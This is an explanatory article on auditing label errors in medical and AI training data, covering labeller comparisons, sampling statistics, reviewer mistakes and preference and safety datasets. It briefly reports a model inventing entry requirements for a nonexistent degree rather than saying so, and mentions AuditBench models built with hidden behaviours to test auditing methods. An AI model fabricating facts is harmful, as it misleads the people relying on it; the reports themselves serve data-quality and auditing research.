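Smit and colleagues fine-tuned a language model on Stanford reports, using only labels from the rule-based CheXpert labeller. On reports held back from training, the model reproduced the rules' labels with an F1 of 0.977. Against a radiologist's labels for the 687 Boston reports, it scored 0.755 and the rules scored 0.743, a difference well within the margin of error. The model got eight more of the roughly 9,600 labels right than the rules did, doing better on negative and uncertain findings but worse on positive ones.

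So the model was about as accurate as the rules overall, but it made somewhat different mistakes:

| Wording in the report | Correct label | Rules | Model trained on the rules' output |
|---|---|---|---|
| "no evidence of pneumothorax or bony fracture" | Fracture: negative | Positive | Negative |
| consolidation "cannot be entirely excluded" | Consolidation: uncertain | Positive | Uncertain |
| "cariomegaly" (misspelt) | Cardiomegaly: positive | Blank | Positive |
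| "acute and/or chronic pulmonary edema" | Edema: positive | Positive | Uncertain |
| "mild cardiomegaly" | Cardiomegaly: positive | Positive | Uncertain |
| "pneumonia is completely resolved" | Pneumonia: negative | Positive | Positive |
| "Heart is mildly enlarged" | Cardiomegaly: positive | Blank | Blank |

In the first three rows, the rules failed on an unusual form of something they normally handled well. The training data contained thousands of correctly labelled negations, and the model seems to have learned what they have in common. In the last row, the rules missed the wording every time because the phrase list included "the heart" and "heart size" but not "heart" alone. The training data therefore contained few labels from which the model could have learned to handle it.

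This suggests that a model can do better than its labeller when the labeller's errors are exceptions to a pattern that the other labels teach correctly. If the labeller always mislabels a certain wording, the model will probably repeat the error. The evidence is a handful of examples that Smit and colleagues selected, and they did not count how many errors the model corrected and how many it repeated. Researchers who work on weak-to-strong generalisation study the general question of whether a capable model can outperform the weaker source of its labels.

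Labels from radiologists fixed many of the inherited errors. Smit and colleagues trained a model, CheXbert, on the rules' output and then on 1,000 reports that radiologists had labelled, plus paraphrases made by translating those reports into German and back. CheXbert scored 0.798, close to the 0.805 that a radiologist scored when judged against a colleague. It got 131 more labels right than the rules did, including those in the last two rows of the table. The rules' labels still helped, since a similar model trained only on the radiologists' labels scored 0.770.

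Researchers have since used CheXbert to label training data for other models. In *ChestPheNoT*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a language model with three billion parameters on its labels for 22,000 MIMIC-CXR reports. On MIMIC-CXR reports labelled by people, the new model had an F1 of 84.2 out of 100 for positive findings, against CheXbert's 88.1. On 200 reports from another institution, it scored 84.6 against CheXbert's 82.6. Supervised fine-tuning alone had only matched CheXbert on these 200 reports, and the lead came from a round of reinforcement learning that again rewarded agreement with CheXbert. The human labels on the MIMIC-CXR reports follow CheXpert's guidelines, which may favour CheXbert. A model can look worse than its labeller on one test set and better on another, so an auditor should compare them on reports from more than one hospital.

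### Labels from language models

Language models now do much of this work without hand-written rules. *Large Language Model–Assisted Cleaning of Report-Derived Labels* (Yamagishi, Takamatsu and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5.4 to relabel 24,434 chest CT reports from CT-RATE, a public dataset whose labels also came from reports. The new labels matched 96.4% of the existing ones. Radiologists reviewed a sample of the disagreements and, excluding three cases in which they accepted both labels, chose GPT-5.4's label in 72 of 97.

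For lymphadenopathy (enlarged lymph nodes), the two sets of labels agreed on only 79.4% of reports, well below the overall rate. This one category out of 18 accounted for about a third of all disagreements. Radiologists sided with GPT-5.4 in 91 of 99 lymphadenopathy disagreements. Some reports appeared to have been labeled as showing enlargement in the existing set just because they mentioned small lymph nodes.

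A review of disagreements cannot find errors that both sets of labels share, so Yamagishi and colleagues also had radiologists label 100 random reports from scratch. The existing labels had an average F1 of 93.8 out of 100, GPT-5.4 had 95.1, and a majority vote of three language models had 96.0. Labels from language models also depend on conventions, such as the instruction in this study's prompt to count a "possible" finding as present. The radiologists judged only the text of the reports, so the study does not measure how well any of the labels match the scans.

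Developers also use language models to label findings that nobody had written rules for. *Comparative Evaluation of Generative AI Models for Chest Radiograph Report Generation* (2025) describes a labeller that covers 76 findings instead of 13 and was trained on a language model's output. *Med-AR* (Prabhu, Sahil and colleagues, 2026) similarly extended the labels of MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert to cover rare findings, for which a few false positives do more damage than for common ones.

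Chavoshi, Trivedi and colleagues (2025) simulated how label errors from large language models affect tests of diagnostic models in *Impact of Label Noise from Large Language Models Generated Annotations*. The relevant measures are sensitivity, the share of patients with the disease whom a model or labeller marks as positive, and specificity, the share of patients without the disease whom it marks as negative.

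Suppose that 1,000 of 10,000 patients have a disease, and a language model labels their reports with perfect sensitivity and 95% specificity. It labels all 1,000 sick patients as positive, but also 5% of the 9,000 healthy ones, which adds 450 false positives. A perfect diagnostic model tested against these labels would flag only the 1,000 sick patients out of the 1,450 labeled positive, so its sensitivity would appear to be 69%.

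For a perfect diagnostic model and a labeller that misses no disease, the apparent sensitivity is

$$\frac{p}{p + (1-p)(1-s)}$$

where p is the share of patients with the disease and s is the labeller's specificity. It falls quickly as the disease becomes rarer:

| Patients with the disease | Labeller's specificity 99% | 95% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 98% | 90% | 81% |
| 10% | 92% | 69% | 53% |
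| 1% | 50% | 17% | 9% |

The paper's abstract gives 53% for a labeller specificity of 95% at 10% prevalence, but its results section and the formula both show that the correct specificity is 90%. For very common diseases, the cases a labeller misses lower the model's apparent specificity instead. If 90% of patients have the disease and the labeller misses a tenth of them, a perfect model appears to have a specificity of 53%.

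In their random trials, Chavoshi and colleagues assumed that the labeller and the diagnostic model make their mistakes independently. But a model trained on that labeller's output may well repeat its mistakes. In the example above, a model that had learned all the labeller's errors would flag the same 1,450 patients, including the 450 healthy ones, and its sensitivity and specificity would both appear to be 100%.

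## Estimating the error rate from an expert-reviewed sample

An auditor can work out from the pipeline where labels are likely to be wrong, but not how many are wrong. Estimating that number requires experts to check some of the labels, and their time is usually the scarcest resource in an audit. At six minutes a label, a physician can check 200 labels in twenty hours. How much those checks reveal about a dataset of 50,000 labels depends on how the auditor picks the labels to check and on what the physician sees and writes down.

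### Drawing the sample

In a simple random sample, every label has the same chance of selection, so the share of wrong labels in the sample is a fair estimate of the share in the dataset. Software should pick the labels at random, because the first 200 rows of a file may all come from one hospital or one template.

A random sample contains few examples of anything rare. If a diagnosis makes up 1% of the dataset, a sample of 200 labels will include about two cases of it. To get more, the auditor can use a stratified sample, which means dividing the dataset into groups and drawing a set number of labels from each. To estimate the overall error rate, the auditor then has to weight each group's error rate by the group's share of the dataset. Weighting can change the estimate a lot, as it did in Rafferty and Rajan's re-check of chest X-ray labels.

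The auditor also has to decide what counts as one item. For *Evaluating Encoder and Decoder Models for Extended Clinical Concept Recognition* (2026), Tsukiji, Kataoka and colleagues re-checked a random sample of 200 Japanese case reports in which nurses had marked the clinically important phrases. Eight reports (4%) had at least one label that needed correcting. The error rate per phrase is probably lower than this rate per report, since one report can contain many marked phrases.

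An error rate also needs a clear denominator. EBM-PICO is a collection of clinical-trial abstracts in which annotators marked the words describing the participants, interventions and outcomes. In *Not so weak PICO*, Dhrangadhariya and Müller (2023) checked 12,960 of its tokens and reported errors in 23.4% of participant tokens, 18.3% of intervention tokens and 20.2% of outcome tokens. Each percentage is a share of the tokens in one class. The 554 participant errors are only 4.3% of all 12,960 tokens checked. The paper does not give the number of tokens in each class, so readers cannot check the percentages against the error counts.

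### What the reviewer sees

Reviewers who can see the existing label may accept it too easily, or reject it too easily if they know that somebody suspects it is wrong. It is safer to have them answer the question from the source material first. After they record their answer, the auditor can show them the existing label and ask whether it is also defensible. This takes longer, but it avoids counting a second correct answer as an error.

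Some evidence suggests that reviewers change their minds when they see others' judgements. In Cecil and Freedman's *Beyond Majority Vote* (2026), medical experts looked for factual errors in sections of chatbots' answers to medical questions. They judged each section on their own, then read comments from earlier annotators and GPT-5 and revised their judgements. Some who had first seen no error decided there was one after reading the comments. The comments may have pointed out real errors, but Cecil and Freedman note that a persuasive comment can also be wrong.

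Even if labels are hidden from reviewers, the choice of items can reveal them. *Leveraging pre-trained language models for mining microbiome-disease relationships* (Karkera, Acharya and Palaniappan, 2023) uses 1,100 sentences, each labelled with the relationship it describes between a microbe and a disease. The team noticed many errors among the 258 labelled "NA", meaning no relationship. Two postdoctoral-level researchers relabelled all 258 independently, reviewed each other's work and agreed on final labels. They judged 178 of the original labels (69%) to be wrong. Anyone who knew how the batch was selected would also have known that every sentence in it was labelled "NA". Mixing in sentences from the other three classes would have hidden the existing labels and shown how often the researchers rejected labels that nobody had suspected of being wrong.

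Reviewers should also not know which result a correction would favour. Dhrangadhariya and Müller corrected the EBM-PICO test set and then used it to compare models. On the participants class, their best model trained on labels from rules and medical vocabularies rose from an F1 of 66.7 to 76.1 with the corrected labels. It overtook a model trained on the hand-made labels, which rose only from 73.0 to 74.4. The second model may have gained less because it had learned from labels with similar errors. But the people who made the corrections had also built the winning model and could have favoured it, a doubt that outside reviewers would have removed.

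### What the reviewer records

The review form needs an option for "cannot be answered from this input", in addition to "right" and "wrong". For *Medmarks* (Warner, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 30 medical tests for language models, a practising physician reviewed samples from four of the question sets. One question asked about a photograph of a patient's nails, but the dataset has no photograph. Another asked for the concentration of the eye drug tropicamide and offered 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.04 without units. A reviewer who has to pick an answer to such a question will guess, and about one guess in four will match the stored answer and make the label look correct.

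That option is different from "I would need to look this up", which Cecil and Freedman's experts chose in 12% of their first judgements. In those cases the question may be good, and the auditor should give the reviewer more time or find another specialist. Leaving these items out of the count would bias the estimate if hard questions are wrong more often.

Reviewers should give a reason for every label they reject. Dhrangadhariya and Müller sorted their 1,903 errors into eight categories:

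| Reason | Errors | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat mention left unmarked | 647 | 34% |
| Extra information included | 284 | 15% |
| Generic mention | 275 | 14% |
| Left unannotated | 177 | 9% |
| Junk | 162 | 9% |
| Inconsistency | 149 | 8% |
| Connecting words | 123 | 6% |
| Punctuation or articles | 86 | 5% |

A third of the errors are repeat mentions that the annotators left unmarked. A script could search the whole dataset for terms marked in one place but not another, without more expert time. Readers can also use the table to decide which errors matter to them. A stray comma inside a marked phrase, for example, is harmless for most purposes.

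A reviewer's reasons for rejecting questions are less useful without counts. Warner and colleagues print examples of faulty questions with the physician's comments, but they don't say how many questions the physician read or rejected, so their review shows what kinds of fault to look for but not the error rate.

### From a count to an interval

Suppose a reviewer finds 40 wrong labels in a random sample of 200. The best estimate is 20%, but another sample of 200 would probably give a slightly different number. The Wilson interval is a good way to express this uncertainty:

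$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

Here p̂ is the share of wrong labels in the sample, n is the number of labels checked, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With p̂ = 0.2 and n = 200:

- The first two terms of the numerator add up to 0.2 + 0.0096 = 0.2096.
- The square root is 0.0287, and multiplying it by 1.96 gives 0.0563.
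- The denominator is 1.0192.

The interval therefore runs from (0.2096 − 0.0563)/1.0192 to (0.2096 + 0.0563)/1.0192, or from 15.0% to 26.1%. These numbers match those from the physician's check of Polisetty and Godavarthi's temporal labels. With the same error rate, 50 checks would give an interval of 11% to 33%, and 800 would give 17% to 23%. Halving the width takes about four times as many checks.

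A simpler formula, p̂ ± 1.96 × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), gives almost the same answer here, but it fails when errors are rare. If a reviewer finds no errors in 100 labels, it gives an interval from 0% to 0%, even though a sample of 100 would contain no errors about 5% of the time if 3% of the labels were wrong (0.97^100 ≈ 0.048). Under the "rule of three", zero errors in n checks still allow an error rate of about 3/n. The Wilson upper limit is slightly higher, at 3.7%, because a two-sided interval leaves only a 2.5% chance on each side.

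For the Japanese case reports, eight errors in 200 gives an interval of about 2% to 8%. Given their 4% estimate, Tsukiji and colleagues sensibly treated their best models as equally good, since the F1 scores differed by no more than 0.003.

### Why templates reduce the value of a sample

The Wilson interval works for 200 labels drawn individually from the whole dataset, even if templates produced them. Auditors may prefer to pick a few templates and check several labels from each, because the reviewer then learns each formula or question type only once. But a fault in one template can make many of its labels wrong, so ten labels from one template provide less evidence than ten from different templates.

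The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures how similar the labels from one template are. At 0, finding one wrong label does not help to predict the next. At 1, each template's labels are either all right or all wrong. If 20% of labels are wrong and ρ is 0.5, a second label from the same template as a wrong one has a 60% chance of being wrong too. With m labels from each template, the variance of the estimate grows by a factor called the design effect:

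$$D = 1 + (m-1)\rho$$

For 200 labels from 20 templates, ten from each, with ρ = 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5. Dividing 200 by 5.5 gives about 36, so the sample is worth only about 36 independent labels. Spreading the same 200 checks over more templates helps a great deal:

| Templates | Labels from each | Design effect | Equivalent independent labels | Interval if 20% are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
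| 20 | 10 | 5.5 | 36 | 10% to 36% |
| 50 | 4 | 2.5 | 80 | 13% to 30% |
| 100 | 2 | 1.5 | 133 | 14% to 28% |
| 200 | 1 | 1 | 200 | 15% to 26% |

An auditor should therefore sample as many templates as possible, then check a few labels from each. If the templates differ in size, each one's chance of selection should be proportional to its number of labels. Otherwise a template with 50 labels would count as much as one with 5,000. If ρ is unknown, checking two labels from each of about 30 templates gives a rough estimate of it.

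If the dataset has few templates, the auditor can sample from all of them. According to Warner and colleagues, the MedCalc-Bench test set has 20 questions for each of 55 clinical calculators. If errors within a calculator have a correlation of 0.5, checking all 20 questions for ten calculators, or 200 in total, would give only about as much information as 19 independent checks. The auditor could instead check four questions for each of the 55 calculators, or 220 in total. The calculators are then strata, and the estimate no longer depends on which ones the auditor picked. Four questions per calculator may still miss a fault that affects only a few patients.

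Source documents can also cause shared errors. In emrQA, the badly cut answers depended on how the notes broke their lines, so an auditor would need to sample notes as well as templates. The 12,960 tokens from EBM-PICO amount to about 49 abstracts, at an average of about 264 tokens each. If Dhrangadhariya and Müller checked whole abstracts, even a correlation of 0.05 between tokens in the same abstract would make the sample only as informative as about 900 independent tokens.

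### Combining suspicious labels with random ones

Checking suspicious labels finds more errors per hour than checking random ones, and most audits include some of these checks. But the error rate among suspicious labels can't be used as the error rate for the whole dataset. Karkera and colleagues found 178 errors among the "NA" labels, which is 69% of those labels but only 16% of the whole corpus. Nobody re-checked the other 842 labels, so if Karkera and colleagues judged the "NA" labels correctly, the overall error rate is at least 16% and could be much higher.

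The same problem affects the re-check of MedExpert, a dataset of chatbot answers about pregnancy and young people's mental health. Cecil and Freedman selected 124 sections that GPT-5 had labelled differently from MedExpert. Medical experts confirmed an error in 78% of the sections that GPT-5 had marked as wrong and MedExpert had not. That figure applies only to those sections, not to MedExpert as a whole. The experts also used a broader definition of error than MedExpert's annotators, who focused on potential harm. One confirmed error concerned the use of stirrups during amniocentesis, a test of the fluid around a fetus. Another, about how much bleeding is normal after the test, could have harmed someone.

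To estimate the rate for the whole dataset, an auditor also has to check some labels that nobody flagged. Suppose that software flags 1,000 of 10,000 labels as suspicious, and experts check 100 random labels from each group:

| Group | Labels in the dataset | Checked | Wrong | Estimated errors in the dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,000 | 100 | 60 | 600 |
| Not flagged | 9,000 | 100 | 4 | 360 |
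| All | 10,000 | 200 | 64 | 960 |

The estimate is 9.6%, far below both the 60% rate among flagged labels and the 32% rate in the combined sample. Counting only the flagged errors would give 6% and miss more than a third of the total. The standard error is

$$\sqrt{\sum_h W_h^2\,\frac{p_h(1-p_h)}{n_h}} = \sqrt{0.1^2 \times \frac{0.6 \times 0.4}{100} + 0.9^2 \times \frac{0.04 \times 0.96}{100}} \approx 0.018$$

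where W is each group's share of the dataset, p its error rate and n the number checked. This gives a rough 95% interval of 6.0% to 13.2%.

More than 90% of the variance comes from the unflagged group, because each error found there represents 90 in the dataset. An auditor would get the most precise estimate by using about four fifths of the checks on that group, which would narrow the interval to about 6.5% to 12.7%. An auditor who mainly wants to repair labels would use most of the checks on the flagged group. Even if the experts had found no errors in the 100 unflagged labels they checked, the upper bound from the rule of three would be about 270 errors in that group.

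### When reviewers miss errors

The calculations so far depend on the reviewers always being right. Cecil and Freedman's main experiment shows how wrong this can be when errors are hard to find in long text. Medical professionals, students training for medical professions and AI researchers marked errors in chatbots' answers, section by section. GPT-5 then looked for errors they had missed. Medical experts and fact-checkers were separately sent 834 sections. For 95% of these sections, the original annotators had disagreed with each other or with GPT-5.

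An individual annotator found only 21% of the sections with errors when measured against the labels that included the medical experts' decisions, and 20% when measured against the fact-checkers' version. When annotators marked an error, they were usually right (87% and 75% of the time, respectively). GPT-5 found 71% and 80% of these sections, but missed some errors that people had caught.

Part of the gap arises because the experts and fact-checkers sometimes counted missing information and bad references as errors, while the annotators' instructions largely left these out. Errors that nobody noticed never reached an expert, so the annotators may have missed even more than estimated. The comparison also favors GPT-5, because its own suggestions helped determine what the experts saw. Fresh runs of GPT-5 and a Gemini model did less well, though they still found far more errors than an individual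 annotator.

Missed errors can also make a good error detector look useless. When Cecil and Freedman kept only the sections on which all annotators agreed and treated their labels as correct, 2% of the errors GPT-5 flagged counted as real, compared with 90% when they included the experts' or fact-checkers' decisions.

An auditor can measure the reviewers' mistakes by mixing in labels with known answers, some correct and some deliberately wrong. If reviewers reject a share h of the wrong labels and a share f of the correct ones, then

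$$\text{true error rate} = \frac{\text{observed rate} - f}{h - f}$$

With h = 0.8 and f = 0.05, an observed rate of 20% means a true rate of 20%, because the missed errors and false alarms cancel out. An observed rate of 6% means a true rate of only 1.3%, so most of the rejected labels are actually correct. It is therefore worth having a second expert confirm each rejected label in a nearly clean dataset before reporting a rate. The planted errors need to resemble real ones, since a reviewer who spots an absurd dose may still miss a wrong dose that looks plausible.

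### What agreement statistics can show

Auditors often have two reviewers check the same items, then report how often the reviewers agree. The raw percentage can mislead when one answer is much more common than the other. In Cecil and Freedman's study, pairs of medical experts judged 114 sections. They agreed on 81% of them, finding an error in 90 and no error in two, and disagreed about the other 22. But 89% of all their judgements were "error", and two people who gave that answer at random 89% of the time would agree about 80% of the time.

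Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

where D_o is the observed disagreement and D_e the disagreement expected by chance. For the medical experts, this is 1 − 0.193/0.203, or about 0.05, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The fact-checkers agreed less often, on 67% of their sections, but their counts give a higher alpha of about 0.15 because their answers were more varied. Cohen's kappa, another common measure, makes a similar correction.

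The 95% interval for the medical experts' alpha runs from −0.12 to 0.27, but a low alpha does not prove that the reviewers were guessing. These sections were in the study mostly because somebody had already disagreed about them, and there were only two of the 114 that the reviewers agreed had no error. Agreement on a random sample could be much better. An auditor should therefore have the second reviewer repeat a random part of the sample, and should publish the full counts alongside any statistic.

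High agreement doesn't prove accuracy either, because two reviewers can overlook the same error. The first annotators agreed in 85% of comparisons, nearly always because neither had marked an error, but many of the sections they passed turned out to contain one.

### One correct answer or several

When reviewers disagree, one approach is to settle on a single answer through discussion or adjudication. Its supporters can point out that much disagreement comes from a reviewer missing a line in the notes or misreading a unit, and that in those cases recording both answers would preserve a mistake as if it were an opinion. Many uses also need a single answer, such as a dose that software will check.

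The other approach keeps every reviewer's judgement. Its supporters argue that disagreement often provides information about the question, which is lost when the judgements are reduced to a single label. Most of the disagreements in the preference data that Xu and colleagues discuss were at least partly of this kind. Even lexicographers can disagree about which dictionary sense a word has in a sentence. In one analysis, Cecil and Freedman gave disputed sections a fractional score, such as 0.33 if one of three reviewers saw an error.

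Measuring the spread of expert opinion on an item takes many more than three reviewers. If 30% of experts hold a minority view, three reviewers will all take the majority view about a third of the time (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.34), and the experts will appear to agree. But using more reviewers per item leaves fewer items in the sample.

Recording a single answer suits questions with a definite answer, such as calculations or values copied from a record, while keeping the reviewers' different answers suits matters of judgement, such as how serious a risk is or which of two good replies is better. In doubtful cases, the auditor can show each reviewer the other's reasons and the source material. If one of them concedes, the disagreement was probably a mistake, and if both stand by their answers, the dataset should probably keep both. It is worth saving the original judgements in either case. The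 nurses who marked the Japanese case reports worked in pairs and discussed their differences until they agreed, but Tsukiji and colleagues did not have the versions from before those discussions. They could not calculate how often the nurses had first disagreed, and some of the "errors" they count against their models may be acceptable alternatives.

An audit can report disputed labels separately. Suppose two experts check 200 labels. Both reject 28, and they disagree on another 24. The error rate is 14% if a label counts as wrong only when both experts reject it, and 26% if one rejection is enough. If a third expert then rejects 12 of the 24 disputed labels, the adjudicated rate is 20%, but the audit should still show that 12% of the labels were disputed.

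## Auditing instruction, preference and safety data

An instruction dataset pairs requests, such as "summarise this article", with written replies. Two competent experts would rarely write the same reply, so reviewers can't check a reply by comparing it with one they write themselves. They need a shared list of error types and outside sources to check the facts in each reply. Preference labels add a further problem because both replies in a pair may be bad.

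### Error types in instruction data

Weber-Genzel, Litschko and colleagues (2023), in *DONKII*, looked for errors in three early instruction datasets. Researchers had built two of them, Public Pool of Prompts (P3) and Super-NaturalInstructions, by writing templates or task descriptions for existing datasets. An OpenAI model wrote the 52,000 examples in the third, Alpaca. The errors fell into six types:

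| Error type | Example |
|---|---|
| Incorrect output | The answer to a multiple-choice question is "1", but the options are A to D |
| Factual or arithmetic error | The average of 10, 12 and 15 is given as 12.67 |
| Noise | The input field contains the words "No input required" |
| Underspecified input | The request is to summarise an article, but the article is missing |
| Model-modality mismatch | A text-only model has to identify a bird in a photograph |
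| Formatting | Missing spaces run words together |

The reply to the prompt with the missing article is a cheerful message about 63 rescued bears. A reviewer who reads only the reply would probably accept it, but it trains a model to invent the article instead of asking for it.

In *DONKII*, Weber-Genzel and colleagues compared the first version of each Super-NaturalInstructions task with the version after peer review. Some outputs had changed in 455 of 1,613 tasks. In 17 of these, three annotators agreed that at least 90% of the changed examples contained an error. That is about 1% of all tasks, but the method misses any errors that the project's reviewers did not correct. For Alpaca, the annotators compared 300 examples missing from a cleaned version of the dataset with similar examples from that version. They agreed on a clear error in about half of the pairs, and 77 of the 146 faulty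 examples were noise. Alpaca's overall error rate is probably much lower, because the 300 examples were ones that volunteers had changed or removed. *DONKII* gives no natural error rate for P3, because Weber-Genzel and colleagues planted the errors they used for testing.

T0, a model trained on P3, had already learned some of the dataset's original errors. For example, one template asked whether two questions had the same meaning, but a processing fault had left every answer blank. When Weber-Genzel and colleagues gave T0 this template, it always returned an empty reply.

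They also trained two versions of another model, one on data with about 8% errors and one on the same data with corrections. The versions scored almost the same, 35.7 and 35.9, on a measure of word overlap with the stored answers. But this test used only tasks absent from the training data, so an error learned for one particular task would not show up. The model trained on errors also answered some of its training questions correctly after seeing wrong answers to them. In the T0 case, every example of the template had the same wrong answer, and nothing in the data contradicted it.

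*AuditBench* (2026) is a collection of models with hidden behaviours for testing auditing methods. In some of its training data, an average of 11.2% of the pairs had a user's message in place of the assistant's reply. The worst affected model invented user messages in 66.3% of its replies to a set of test prompts. After the researchers corrected the data and retrained the model, the figure fell to 0.6%. Half of the prompts came from conversations that had already triggered the fault, so it was probably less common in ordinary use. A script that checks who wrote the last message in each example would have caught the misplaced messages before training.

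### Impossible questions from a template

Scripts that check the form of the data cannot detect false replies. *Fine-Tuning a 7B Advisor on Free-Tier GPUs* (Hosen, 2025) describes a dataset of 2,676 synthetic conversations between students and a study-abroad advisor. Software created the questions by filling templates with values from lists of countries, degrees and funding sources, and Gemini 1.0 Pro, an older Google model, wrote all the replies.

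The software combined the values without checking that the combinations existed. One question was about an "MS in Data Science at Harvard Medical School", which has no such programme. Gemini should have told the student this, but it made up entry requirements instead.

Five validation scripts then checked the dataset. Every conversation had the right format and alternated between student and advisor, and there were no empty fields or duplicates. A conversation about a fictional programme can pass all of these checks, and combining values freely even helps to avoid duplicates. A better check would have been to list every distinct pair of institution and degree and look each one up, which takes far less work than reading thousands of replies.

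Hosen fine-tuned a small open model, Mistral-7B, on the conversations and compared it with the original on 50 held-out questions. The tuned model's replies were closer to the stored replies, which came from the same pipeline. But a language model acting as a blind judge preferred the original model on 23 questions and the tuned one on nine, with 18 ties. Hosen then checked some of the replies on which the judge had scored the two models differently against government, university and programme websites. The tuned model had made four factual errors that the original had not, and Hosen traced all four to similar errors in the training data:

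| Subject | Tuned model's error | Related error in the training data |
|---|---|---|
| Health cover in Australia | International students can join Medicare after six months | They may be eligible after 12 months |
| Scholarships for Brazilians in Bangladesh | Names scholarships that Hosen could not establish exist | Offers Commonwealth scholarships to Brazilians, though Brazil is not a member |
| Medical degrees | Explains how to apply for a "Bachelor of Medicine" at Stanford, which has no such degree | Gives entry requirements for a "Bachelor of Medicine" at Oxford |
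| Harvard Medical School | All applicants must take the GRE, a general graduate test | Invents requirements for the data science programme |

The errors are similar, but the wording differs. The Australian case is the most convincing because both replies wrongly assume that students become eligible after living in Australia for a while. The Oxford case is weaker because Oxford's medical degree does include a Bachelor of Medicine, although the template used the wrong name for it.

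Hosen also estimated how common errors were in the training data. In a random sample of 40 replies, the judge, a single language model, found a clearly false or invented claim in 11 (28%, 95% interval 16% to 43%). Including less certain errors raised the count to 16 (40%, interval 26% to 55%). The sample is small, and no person checked the judge's verdicts. To learn more about the cause, Hosen suggests testing whether the tuned model also gets worse on questions for which the related training replies are correct.

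### Recent medical instruction data

Teams that build medical instruction datasets now often have a language model screen every reply and have clinicians check some or all of them. Published checks by outsiders appear scarce, so most recent figures come from people who built or used the data.

In *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection*, Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5.6 Sol to score the harmfulness of every reply in HealthCareMagic-100k, a widely used set of patients' questions and doctors' replies from an online consultation service. Only 27.7% of the replies scored 1 or 2 on the five-point scale, which counts as relatively safe. The same model rewrote 45,000 replies, and clinicians reviewed 25,000 of the rewrites.

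This does not mean that 72% of the doctors were wrong, because the rubric was designed for chatbots that talk to patients. One of its five risks is practising medicine without a licence, so a diagnosis or prescription could count as unsafe even though a doctor may give one. Shi and colleagues found that clinicians agreed with a language-model judge on 88.8% of a sample, but those replies came from models the researchers had trained, so it is unclear how often clinicians would agree with the scores for the original dataset.

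For *SafeMed-R1* (Ding, Bian and colleagues, 2026), a Chinese medical model, 160 physicians took two months to review 362,130 question-answer pairs, including the reasoning behind each answer. The final dataset has 311,088 pairs, each approved by at least two clinicians, or about 3,900 approvals per physician. At six minutes each, these would take more than two months of full-time work, so many of the reviews were probably quick.

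The physicians left 81% of the pairs unedited but did not necessarily find those answers complete. Among pairs with full records, about 95% scored 1 for completeness on a scale of 0 to 2, and another 5.4% scored 0. Medical accuracy was much better, with only 0.44% scoring 0. A dataset's documentation should report completeness and accuracy scores separately, because a single approval rate doesn't show how often answers leave out information.

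Some smaller audits also check different parts of an example separately. In *QUEST* (2026), which trains research agents on synthetic tasks, five annotators checked 100 random open-ended examples from the final fine-tuning data. Two had unclear tasks, four had faulty scoring criteria and two had faulty reports. An example could take more than an hour to inspect, so checking the whole dataset this way would take a lot of annotator time.

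Written reference answers in medical tests can be much worse. *ClinicalBench* (2026) tests question answering over hospital records. In 241 reviews, one emergency physician rated the reference answer fully correct only 44% of the time and outright wrong 29.5% of the time. The physician scored answers from two versions of a system, so many reference answers were probably counted twice. Errors in the reference answers also caused 63% of the cases in which the automatic scorer wrongly rejected a model's answer.

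### Better is not always good

A preference label can be right even when the preferred reply is harmful, because the other reply may be worse. For the "harmless" part of Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset, crowd workers tried to provoke harmful replies from a model and judged which of two replies was more harmful. In *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024) read a random sample of about 4,200 preferred replies and found 11.8% acceptable, 44.5% harmless only because the model had failed to give a useful answer, and 43.7% harmful.

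The crowd workers may have judged all these pairs correctly, but a problem arises when someone uses the chosen replies as examples of good behaviour. In a common training recipe, which Chehbouni and colleagues also used, a model learns to reproduce the chosen replies before it trains on the pairs. That first step treats even the harmful replies as correct labels. An auditor should therefore ask reviewers which reply is better and, separately, whether the better one is acceptable.

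*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) gives error rates for the preferences in public datasets that range from minor to nearly 50%. Random choices would produce a rate of 50%. Some of this "noise" is probably honest disagreement, but some of it is plain mistakes. *RE-PO* (2025) gives an example from a dataset derived from UltraFeedback, whose preferences came from language models. The request was to assign a text to a category. Both replies gave the correct category number, but the preferred one continued with a long series of unrequested problems, some with wrong answers.

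A trained model's accuracy is a poor warning sign for such mistakes. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) trained reward models, which predict the preferred reply, on the Helpful and Harmless data after randomly swapping some of the labels. Swapping 10% reduced accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points. With half swapped, the models relied more on length, and the correlation between a reply's length and its score rose from 0.16 to 0.39. Consistent errors could be even harder to notice than these random ones if the test pairs contained them too.

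Auditors can also check which reply other reward models score higher. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) did this for several open datasets and found fewer conflicts in code, where a missing feature or syntax error is easy to spot. Some methods cannot give an error rate. *Clean First, Align Later* (2025) describes one where the auditor picks what percentage of pairs to treat as wrong, and the method selects those with the smallest difference in score between the chosen and rejected replies.

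### Safety labels and their neighbours

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Unmasking and Improving Data Credibility*, audited safety labels without training a model on them. Their method, published at the ICLR 2024 conference, has three steps:

1. Software converts each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings are close together.
2. It assumes that close neighbours have the same true label. From how often their recorded labels agree, it estimates how often each class is mislabelled.
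3. It ranks the labels by how well they match their neighbours' labels, then flags and changes the worst matches. The estimate from the second step determines how many.

Zhu and colleagues applied this method to 11 sets of labels. Seven were different labels for Civil Comments, a collection of about two million online comments. The others came from two Anthropic datasets and from BeaverTails and SafeRLHF, two sets of chatbot conversations from Peking University. The method flagged between 2.2% and 15.1% of the labels in each set, averaging 6.2%. The table shows how well a small language model, BERT, performed after training on the original or the changed labels. The test included only examples on which the two sets of labels agreed.

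| Dataset | Labels flagged | BERT score, original labels | BERT score, changed labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civil Comments, toxicity (F1) | 4.8% | 72.5 | 74.3 |
| SafeRLHF (accuracy) | 4.5% | 90.2 | 91.3 |
| BeaverTails (accuracy) | 7.0% | 91.6 | 92.1 |
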